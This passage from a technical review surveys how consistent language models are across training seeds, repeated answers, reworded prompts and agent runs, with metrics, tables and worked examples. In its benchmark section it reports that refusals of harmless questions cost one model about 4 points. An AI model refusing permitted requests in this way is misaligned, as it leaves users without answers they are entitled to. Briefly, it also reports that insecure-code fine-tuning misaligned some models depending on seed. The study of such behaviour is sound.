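The Sokoban model fine-tuned on fixed prompts would score 0% on a test that renamed the moves, although it could solve more than 90% of the puzzles. The Gemma model would also score 0% if it were trained with RL under label A and tested under label B, on questions that the original model answered about as well as any others. Stopping early can also mislead an evaluator, because scores may fall before they rise, as the programming scores did in the repeated Qwen3 runs described earlier.

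The same caution applies to testing what harm fine-tuning could cause. Among the 11 models that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested with two seeds, fine-tuning on insecure code clearly misaligned two with the first seed and five with the second. A single fine-tuning run can therefore be unrepresentative, and an evaluator who wants to rule out an ability or a harm needs to vary at least the seed, the data format and the length of training.

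## How consistently do current models answer a repeated or reworded question?

Developers train the leading chatbots on a wide range of tasks after pretraining. Everyone who uses a given model gets the same weights, so users never see the variation between training runs. They can still get different answers to the same question, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random and people phrase the question differently. Researchers study this by asking a model a question several times or in several forms. If broad training had fixed the failures of models fine-tuned on a single task, the answers should hardly change.

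### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at a question. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal *p*. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. A programmer who can test several drafts and keep one that works needs a high pass@k, while a company whose chatbot answers customers unsupervised needs a high pass^k.

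Small error rates add up over repeated answers. A model that is right 97% of the time has an 88.5% chance of getting four answers in a row right (0.97⁴) and a 61.4% chance of getting sixteen in a row right (0.97¹⁶).

A benchmark averages over many questions, though, and some are harder than others. These three invented models all get 97% of single attempts right:

| Invented model | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
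|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97% of the time on every question | 100.0% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| Always right on 94% of questions, right half the time on 6% | 99.6% | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| Always right on 97% of questions, always wrong on 3% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

For a given average accuracy, pass^k is lowest when the model is equally likely to fail every question. A higher observed pass^k means the errors are concentrated in particular questions. In the last row, asking a failed question again never helps, but a developer could find every failure by trying each question once.

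### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that applies both measures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) started from elementary chatbot mistakes shared on social media, then wrote new questions that each test one skill, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and that would look absurd for a leading model to get wrong.

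Each question also has three variants, which change details such as names, the order of clauses or the picture, and may change the right answer, but test the same skill at the same intended difficulty. Like the original questions, the variants had to make at least one model fail. The final benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 316 of the prompts include a picture.

Four people tried each original question without tools, and the team kept only the questions that at least three of them answered correctly. On the final set, 90.8% of people's answers were right. These people didn't see the variants or answer a question twice, so there is no human score to compare with the models' family scores.

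Each model answered every prompt six times. If *c* of the six answers were correct, the two scores for that prompt are

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4)/C(6, 4) and pass^4 = C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. These are the chances that at least one, or all, of four answers drawn from the six are correct.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@4 | pass^4 |
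|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Family pass^4 is the chance that all sixteen answers drawn from a family of four prompts, four per prompt, are correct. It equals the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores. The measure is strict, so a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right scores only 33.3%.

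Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the sixteen answers is correct, which makes it very lenient. A model that always fails three of the four prompts still scores 100% if it answers the other one correctly in at least three of six attempts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows the top five and three others. The last column, calculated from the first, shows what family pass^4 would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

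| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
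| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | below 1% |

The top five models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Small gaps in single-attempt accuracy became much larger on family pass^4. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. About 4 of those points came from refusals to answer harmless questions, which count as failures.

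### Repeated failures and changing answers

GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differed by less than half a point, so repeating a question rarely changed whether it answered correctly. It got about 2% of the prompts wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time. Its family score is lower mainly because many families with a failure contain just one such prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was far less consistent, with a 31-point gap between pass@4 and pass^4. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never got right, and the other half came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

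A model needs to answer only one version of a question correctly to succeed on family pass@4. The leading models' near-perfect scores on this measure therefore don't support Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that these models rarely fail the tasks for lack of ability. The pass@4 scores for single prompts show that even the best models could hardly ever answer some prompts, although they could usually answer closely related ones.

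The top 12 models' failures on the four prompts in a family were only weakly related. If they were unrelated, a model's family pass^4 would be about (pass^4)⁴, which is 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The actual figure was 80.5%, and the difference across the 12 models ranged from 1.9 to 7.8 points. When one of these models gave any wrong answers in a family, they were all on a single prompt in 61 to 85% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who tests one version of a question therefore can't assume that the model will handle the others.

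Many of the errors come from questions with pictures. One language model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. A second model attributed 72% to the same cause. The top nine models scored 83 to 97% on families without pictures and 64 to 89% on families with them. More reasoning before the answer helped mainly with text and symbols. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1 to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9% on visual ones.

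The team selected prompts that made models fail, so these scores are not failure rates for everyday questions. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting the prompts, so the selection did not target those models' particular weaknesses.

Newer models were also much steadier. The team used none of the models in this table to select the questions:

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 |
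|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

### Instructions with small changes

Rewording can cause failures without any pictures. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. One of them asks for a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words. For each prompt, a language model wrote nine "cousins", three of each kind:

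- a rephrasing, such as a request for "a blog-style article" of at least 400 words;
- the original prompt with an added instruction that doesn't conflict with it, such as a rule about blank lines between paragraphs;
- a version with a changed requirement or task, such as "around 450 words".

The main measure in the resulting benchmark, IFEval++, is reliable@10, the share of groups in which a model satisfies the original prompt and all nine cousins. The model answers each prompt once and always picks the most probable next word, so differences between its answers come from changes in the prompt, not random sampling. The program checks only the original kind of requirement, not the added instructions or the quality of the writing.

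Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The table's middle columns show how often a model correctly answered the original and all three cousins of one kind.

| Model | Original prompts | With rephrasings | With added instructions | With changed requirements or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
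| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

The paper reports these falls in relative terms. GPT-5, the steadiest model, fell by 18.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, the least steady, fell by 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%, or about 36 percentage points.

Much of the drop comes from requiring ten correct answers instead of one. A model with a 4.1% chance of error on every prompt, however worded, would match GPT-5's accuracy on the originals but get all ten right only 65.8% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Comparing accuracy on one prompt with success on all ten therefore can't show how much the rewording hurt performance.

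Of the different kinds of cousin prompt, pure rephrasing hurt performance least for all four models in the table. The other changes can make the task harder, since "around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400 words". In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues varied only the requested length in 48 prompts, from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. Qwen3-8B's success changed sharply with the number, even between "at most 600" and "at most 610". A user would expect a model that can follow one of these prompts to follow the other, even if the two don't count as the same question.

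High accuracy on the original prompts didn't always mean high reliability. Among the 26 open models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked 17th on the originals but seventh on all ten. Newer models from the same developer usually did better, but the experiment didn't include the models that led Humanity's First Exam.

### Repeated runs of agents

An agent uses tools and takes many steps, so a small difference early can lead to a different outcome. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) at Princeton University. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results don't cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

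The Princeton team tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench, from which Kelly and colleagues took pass^k, simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks. Each agent tried every task five times and also received five paraphrases of it. The team turned off random sampling where possible, but small differences remained in how the hardware carries out the calculations. Reasoning models kept their default settings because users can't turn off their sampling.

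The team divides reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results. The team reports it separately, because an average could hide rare but serious harm. The overall reliability score is the average of the other three:

| Part | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | For outcomes, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs |
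| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives paraphrases, faulty tools and changed data formats | Accuracy after the change divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or in none, scores 1 for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. For predictability, an agent that says it is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

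Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and tiny ones on GAIA. Even the newest models still produced inconsistent outcomes. Most agents handled faulty tools and changed data formats well, while sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely between models. Agents' stated confidence moved closer to their actual success rates on average, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

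The formula for consistency may account for some of this slow progress. An agent that always fails a task is scored as perfectly consistent, and its score drops when it starts to succeed occasionally. This may also be why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* gives another reason, that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. The two explanations could both be true, and comparing models only on tasks that both usually solve would help to separate them.

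The robustness score measures only a fall in the average. If a paraphrase makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the score is still 1, even though twenty outcomes have changed.

### Prompt formatting and rigid grading

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues drew attention to how much a prompt's format, such as its layout, could affect a model's benchmark score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which changing the answer labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

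Scoring methods are a suspected cause of the inconsistency measured when questions are repeated or reworded. Many multiple-choice evaluations compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and count the most probable one as its choice, without using a written answer. Other scoring programs search the written answer for an exact pattern and mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

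Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1 mini, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They scored the answers both with the usual programs and with a language model that judged whether each written answer meant the same as the official one. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

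For mathematics problems, however, the usual scoring program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, and its scores were about as steady as those from a language model judge.

An average score can stay steady while individual answers change. People checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, and right under some templates but wrong under others on the remaining 27%. The share of questions with consistent results ranged from 52% on a set of difficult science questions to 88% on short factual ones. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling explains little of this variation. Gains and losses on different questions apparently cancelled out, much as they did between training runs on MNLI.

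The experiment suggests that better grading can largely solve the problem for someone who wants to rank models, but anyone relying on a single answer still has reason to worry about the wording, at least with these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The more recent *Brittlebench* results, described earlier, are consistent with this.

### Rewordings that aren't equivalent

It is hard to write several versions of a question that are equally clear and difficult, and mistakes make models look less consistent than they are. Before its final audit, Humanity's First Exam had 251 question families whose original version most people could answer. The audit removed 115 of them, nearly half, because of problems such as an ambiguous prompt, a wrong official answer or variants that changed the task.

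The variants that passed the audit still differ in difficulty. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three prompts in the family produced only 11 wrong answers in total. So many models from three companies are unlikely to have failed the same variant by chance. Since the variant passed the audit, a small change probably made it harder, but an error that the auditors missed would produce the same pattern.

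Grading errors probably remain too. A language model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% as possibly correct. Even one misgraded answer can cut a family's score from 100% to 33%.

However, faulty grading is unlikely to explain all the inconsistency. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy and predictability were clearly better on these 26 tasks than on all 50, which makes sense because a confident agent no longer lost points for correctly solving a task whose official answer was wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

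Models can fail to change their answer when a change to the question requires it. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one in the prompt. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the prompt had changed the riddle's key condition. The altered wording is a fair test because a careful reader would have noticed the difference.

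## How should the variation be measured, and how many runs does it take?

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far report a mean score and a standard deviation for a few runs. Readers can't tell from those two numbers whether the runs fail on the same inputs, how much of the spread comes from the choice of test questions, or whether the next run would do much worse. Answering these questions requires other measures, and often more runs than researchers train.

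### Overall scores and single answers

The usual measure for overall scores is the standard deviation, which is roughly the distance between a typical run's score and the mean. For *S* runs with scores *ζ*₁, …, *ζ*_S and mean *m*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, calculate

VAR = √[(1/*S*) Σᵢ (*ζ*ᵢ − *m*)²].

Despite its name, this measure is a standard deviation in percentage points, not a variance, because it includes a square root. Many researchers divide by *S* − 1 instead of *S*, which gives a result about 12% higher for five runs.

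For single answers, they compare two runs, A and B, on the same *N* inputs. Consistency (CON) is the share of inputs on which the two runs give the same answer, and correct-consistency (ACC-CON) is the share on which both are right:

CON = (1/*N*) Σₜ 1[*y*ₜᴬ = *y*ₜᴮ]

ACC-CON = (1/*N*) Σₜ 1[*y*ₜᴬ = *y*ₜᴮ = *r*ₜ]

Here *r*ₜ is the right answer to input *t*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. With five runs, they average over the ten possible pairs.

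Suppose a test has five yes-or-no questions, and run A gets the first three right while run B gets the last three right. Both score 60%, so VAR is 0. But the two runs give the same answer only on the third question, so CON and ACC-CON are both 20%.

Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. All the test data was in-distribution. Five of the tasks, each with two possible answers, show how the measures can differ:

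| Task | Mean accuracy | VAR | CON | ACC-CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage correct?) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| COPA (which of two causes or effects is likelier?) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% | 57.0% |

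On WiC, the standard deviation of accuracy was less than 3 points, yet two runs gave different answers to a fifth of the inputs. Even on BoolQ, where the scores were almost identical, about one answer in twenty depended on the seed.

If a task has only two possible answers, exactly one run is right whenever two runs disagree, so mean accuracy equals ACC-CON + (1 − CON)/2. For COPA, this gives 57.0 + 16.2 = 73.2%. Readers can therefore calculate correct-consistency (ACC-CON) for such a task from the accuracy and consistency a paper reports. With more than two possible answers, two runs can disagree and both be wrong, so the formula no longer holds.

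A large VAR may reflect failed training runs rather than an unstable task. RTE, a small natural language inference dataset, is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Mean accuracy was 84.0% on the GLUE version but 69.6% on the SuperGLUE version, which also had the highest VAR of all, 18.2. Since the task is the same, some of the SuperGLUE runs probably failed to train properly, as some of Gong and colleagues' runs apparently did.

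Larger training sets went with only slightly steadier results across the 13 tasks, with training set size having a correlation of −0.25 with VAR and 0.41 with consistency. With so few tasks, even a correlation of 0.41 could easily arise by chance, and the tasks differ in much more than size. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) varies the amount of data for a single classifier. The standard deviation was 1.6 points for two runs on 20% of the data and 0.7 points for two runs on 50%. Four runs on all the data scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. Two runs give only a rough standard deviation, but four scores that close together would be very unlikely if the spread were still 1.6 points.

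### Spread that comes from the test set

Part of the spread in scores can come from the finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, estimated how large this effect was in the 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each size of BERT described at the start. Standard deviations from separate causes don't add up, but variances do, so the comparison requires squaring them:

| | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
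|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation on the test set | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data | 0.21 | 2.08 |
| Variance on the test set | 0.640 | 5.018 |
| Estimated variance on unlimited test data | 0.044 | 4.326 |
| Share of variance due to the finite test set | 93% | 14% |

To make the estimate, let *e*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets example *i* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For a test set of *n* examples, the estimated true variance between runs is

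(*n*/(*n* − 1)) × [Var(error rate) − (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Var(*e*ᵢ)].

The sum is the variance the error rate would have if errors on different examples were independent. A run that is really better than the others tends to do better on many examples at once, which adds variance beyond this amount. Zhou and colleagues made the same distinction in 2020, splitting a score's variance into a part from independent changes and a part from changes that occur together. They recommend reporting the two parts separately, since the independent part shows how stable a model's individual answers are.

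A simpler check is to split the test set in half and see whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. Jordan did this with 60,000 small image classifiers. The runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so choosing a seed by its test score would have brought almost no benefit.

Runs can differ more under distribution shift. Jordan trained another 1,000 image classifiers on photographs and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. A finite test set therefore explains many small in-distribution (ID) spreads well, but explains spreads on unfamiliar inputs less well.

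### Predictive multiplicity

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models give conflicting answers to the same input. It matters most when the answer affects someone directly, for example if a model trained with one seed approves a loan application that the same model trained with another seed rejects.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied language models that classify rows of a table. They turned each row into sentences giving each column's name and value, then fine-tuned the T0 model 40 times on each dataset with different seeds. They treated models as equally good within a margin of two percentage points in accuracy.

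They used several measures of conflict. Arbitrariness is the share of inputs on which at least two of the models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if another model replaced a chosen reference model. Pairwise disagreement is the average share of inputs on which two models differ, or 1 − CON. After training on 512 examples, three of the datasets gave these results:

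| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Arbitrariness | Discrepancy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 72% | 23% | 12% | 7% |
| Heart | 82% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Car | 94% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Among 40 credit models, any two disagreed on 7% of applicants on average, but 23% of applicants got different answers from different models. This second figure, the arbitrariness, can rise but not fall as models are added, so a figure from 40 models isn't comparable with one from five.

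### A consistency score from one model

Training 40 models to check one is expensive. Hamman and colleagues propose a score, which they call local stability, that requires only a single fine-tuned model. They make *k* slightly altered copies of an input by adding small random changes to the numbers that represent it inside the model. If *f*(*x*) is the model's probability for its chosen answer, the score is

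*S* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) − (1/*k*) Σᵢ |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|,

where *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the altered copies. The score is high when the model is confident about the copies and that confidence hardly changes between them. In this invented example, the model is equally confident about two applicants:

| | *f*(*x*) | *f* for three altered copies | Mean | Mean difference from *f*(*x*) | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
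| Applicant 1 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let *g*(*x*) be the target function that fine-tuning approximates. Then *g*(*x*) ≥ *S* − *ε* with probability at least

1 − e^(−*kε*²/32).

The proof assumes that *g* and the fine-tuned models are smooth functions, that the models' predictions average out to *g*(*x*), and that near the input each model's outputs and slopes are close to those of *g* on average. The minimum *ε* depends on how close they are, so if the models differ widely near the input, *ε* must be large and the guarantee is useless. The proof therefore assumes much of the similarity between runs that a user would want to check.

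The guarantee is also weak at the sample size used in the experiments. With *k* = 30 altered copies and *ε* = 0.3, the formula gives a probability of at least 8%. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,065 copies. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the models' average, so a few models could still give the opposite answer.

The evidence for the score comes from experiments. For models trained on 128 examples, the score's rank correlation with pairwise disagreement was 0.91 on Car and 0.90 on Heart, ignoring the sign, compared with 0.26 and 0.46 for the model's plain confidence. On German Credit, the score did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.54 against 0.57. The score also saves time. On a dataset of people's incomes, training and testing 100 models took about nine hours, while training one model and computing the score took 24 minutes.

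Other runs may agree on an answer even if its score is low, and a high-scoring answer can still be wrong. The experiments used ordinary held-out rows, so they don't show whether the score still works on inputs from a different source.

### Separating runs from conditions

To study runs and input conditions together, a team can test every run under every condition and split each score into five parts:

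score = mean + run effect + condition effect + interaction + noise.

The run effect is how much better or worse a run does than the others on average, and the condition effect is how much easier or harder a condition is for all the runs. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular run does under a particular condition than expected from those two effects, apart from noise. The two invented experiments below have the same averages for every run and every condition.

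| Steady case | Ordinary | Typing errors | Reworded | Run's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Run 2 | 88% | 78% | 68% | 78% |
| Run 3 | 86% | 76% | 66% | 76% |
| Mean | 88% | 78% | 68% | 78% |

| Erratic case | Ordinary | Typing errors | Reworded | Run's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Run 2 | 88% | 63% | 83% | 78% |
| Run 3 | 86% | 81% | 61% | 76% |
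| Mean | 88% | 78% | 68% | 78% |

Run 1 scores 2 points above the overall mean of 78%, and scores on reworded questions average 10 points below it. Adding these effects to the mean predicts 78 + 2 − 10 = 70% for run 1 on reworded questions. In the steady case, run 1 scores exactly 70%, and the same calculation gives the exact score for every other cell. In the erratic case, run 1 scores 60%, so the interaction is −10 points. Run 2 has a predicted score of 68% on reworded questions and an actual score of 83%, so its interaction is +15 points.

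In the steady case, a team could test one run under all three conditions and predict the other runs from their ordinary scores alone. In the erratic case, the team would have to test every run on reworded questions to find out how it handles them. The interaction is therefore what makes failures hard to predict. It accounts for 53% of the variation in the second table, while the condition accounts for 45% and the run effect for only 2%. A paper that averaged each run over the three conditions would report scores of 80, 78 and 76%, and the runs would look almost the same.

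Effective robustness involves a similar subtraction, but its prediction comes from how other models' ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores are related.

With only one score per cell, part of what looks like interaction may be noise. If each cell came from 100 questions, the random choice of questions could move a score of 68% by about 5 points. Run 3's interactions of 5 points would then mean little, but run 2's 15 points would be harder to dismiss. Using more questions reduces this noise, and so does repeating any test in which the model samples its answers.

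*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies an extended version of this split to language models that grade texts. In its simulation, three models grade 120 texts, using four wordings of the instructions and five repeats. Kishore chose the effect sizes in advance, so the results illustrate the method and aren't estimates for real models. Repeats with the same model and wording had a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is full agreement. But the reliability of a single grade was only 0.74 once other acceptable models and wordings counted as sources of error. Asking the same model five times raised this to 0.78, whereas asking three models once each raised it to 0.87. Repeating one model's grade helped less because it doesn't reduce the models' disagreement about which texts are better.

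### Seeing a rare bad run

A few runs can give a fair estimate of the average but usually miss a rare failure. If a share *q* of all possible runs fail, the chance that *n* runs include no failures is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of bad runs | Chance that 3 runs miss them | Chance that 5 runs miss them | Chance that 10 runs miss them | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 9 |
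| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

If one run in ten is bad, a team that trains five will see no bad runs 59% of the time, and it would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five good runs are therefore weak evidence that bad runs are rare. Even if 45% of runs were bad, five in a row would still be good about 5% of the time.

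Such failures do occur in larger models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 after flipping 40% of the labels in its training data. With one seed the model was unharmed, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed. The mean would describe none of these results, so listing the individual scores is more useful. The noise was severe, however, and the experiment can't show how common such collapses are with clean data.

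### Comparing two training methods

A team that wants to know whether one training method beats another faces a different calculation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

*n* = 2[(*z*₁ + *z*₂)*σ*/Δ]²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference the team hopes to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. If *σ* is 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per method. Detecting half that difference takes about four times as many, 63.

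The *σ* must come from separately trained runs. Fluctuations between checkpoints of one run, or differences between prompts, can't replace it.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured variation between seeds only after comparing several training sets and methods for making models reason in Greek, using one run for each. The team then trained one setup with three seeds, which gave the three runs described earlier. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. Nearly all the differences the team had been interpreting were smaller than that range, and it withdrew five conclusions.

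The usual margin of error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, which covers only the variation from the choice of questions. If that is a 95% margin, the corresponding standard deviation is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was then about two and a half times as large, and the variance more than six times as large. The earlier statement that training variance was about twice as large therefore fits the figures in points better than it fits the variances.

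They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per method for a 90% chance of detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. These numbers are very uncertain because three runs are too few to estimate *σ* precisely. The 95% interval for *σ* runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of seeds for the larger effect could be anywhere from 3 to about 400. That interval also assumes normally distributed scores, and there is some reason to doubt this because two runs scored near 76 and one near 69.

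Some results, such as the finding that the models always reasoned in Greek, needed far fewer runs. The team also had enough evidence to support one accuracy difference of 6.9 points, because that comparison used 15 separately trained models instead of two. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a thousand.

The number of seeds needed also depends on the measure. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimates this number for speech models. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take one seed on one measure of unequal accuracy between ethnic groups, five on another, and 94 on a measure for accents. Increasing the training audio from 460 to 960 hours cut the requirement from five seeds to one. Because the estimates come from only six runs, they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, so the figure of 94 is best read as more seeds than is practical to train.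 A seed count from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another, and a team would do better to start with a small pilot on its own data.

### Error bars for a test score

An error bar shows how much a score might change for a particular reason, such as a different choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* independent questions, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points.

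Error bars need to be wider when test questions are related. Many questions in DROP share a passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The same correction matters for sets of reworded questions and for tests made from templates, such as HANS.

A comparison of two models is more precise if both answer the same questions. Suppose run A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and run B gets 82%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.8 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be chance. But suppose that only B is right on 40 of the questions, only A is right on 20, and the results match on the rest. The standard error of the difference is then √[(0.06 − 0.02²)/1,000], or 0.8 points. That makes it fairly clear that run B is better than run A on questions of this kind, though it would take more runs to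 show that B's training method is better.

Averaging several sampled answers to each question also makes scores steadier. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two models at around 50% accuracy must typically differ by 11 points before the difference is clear. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Miller warns against steadying scores by making the model always choose its most probable words, because this can change the average score and make the differences between questions larger.

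Wang points out that error bars based on training with several seeds and testing on the same questions miss the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap, a test that accounts for variation in both seeds and test examples by repeatedly resampling them. They used it to compare gender bias in models from two pretraining seeds, after training 25 further pronoun classifiers on each. The difference in correlation was 0.20, too large to attribute to chance.

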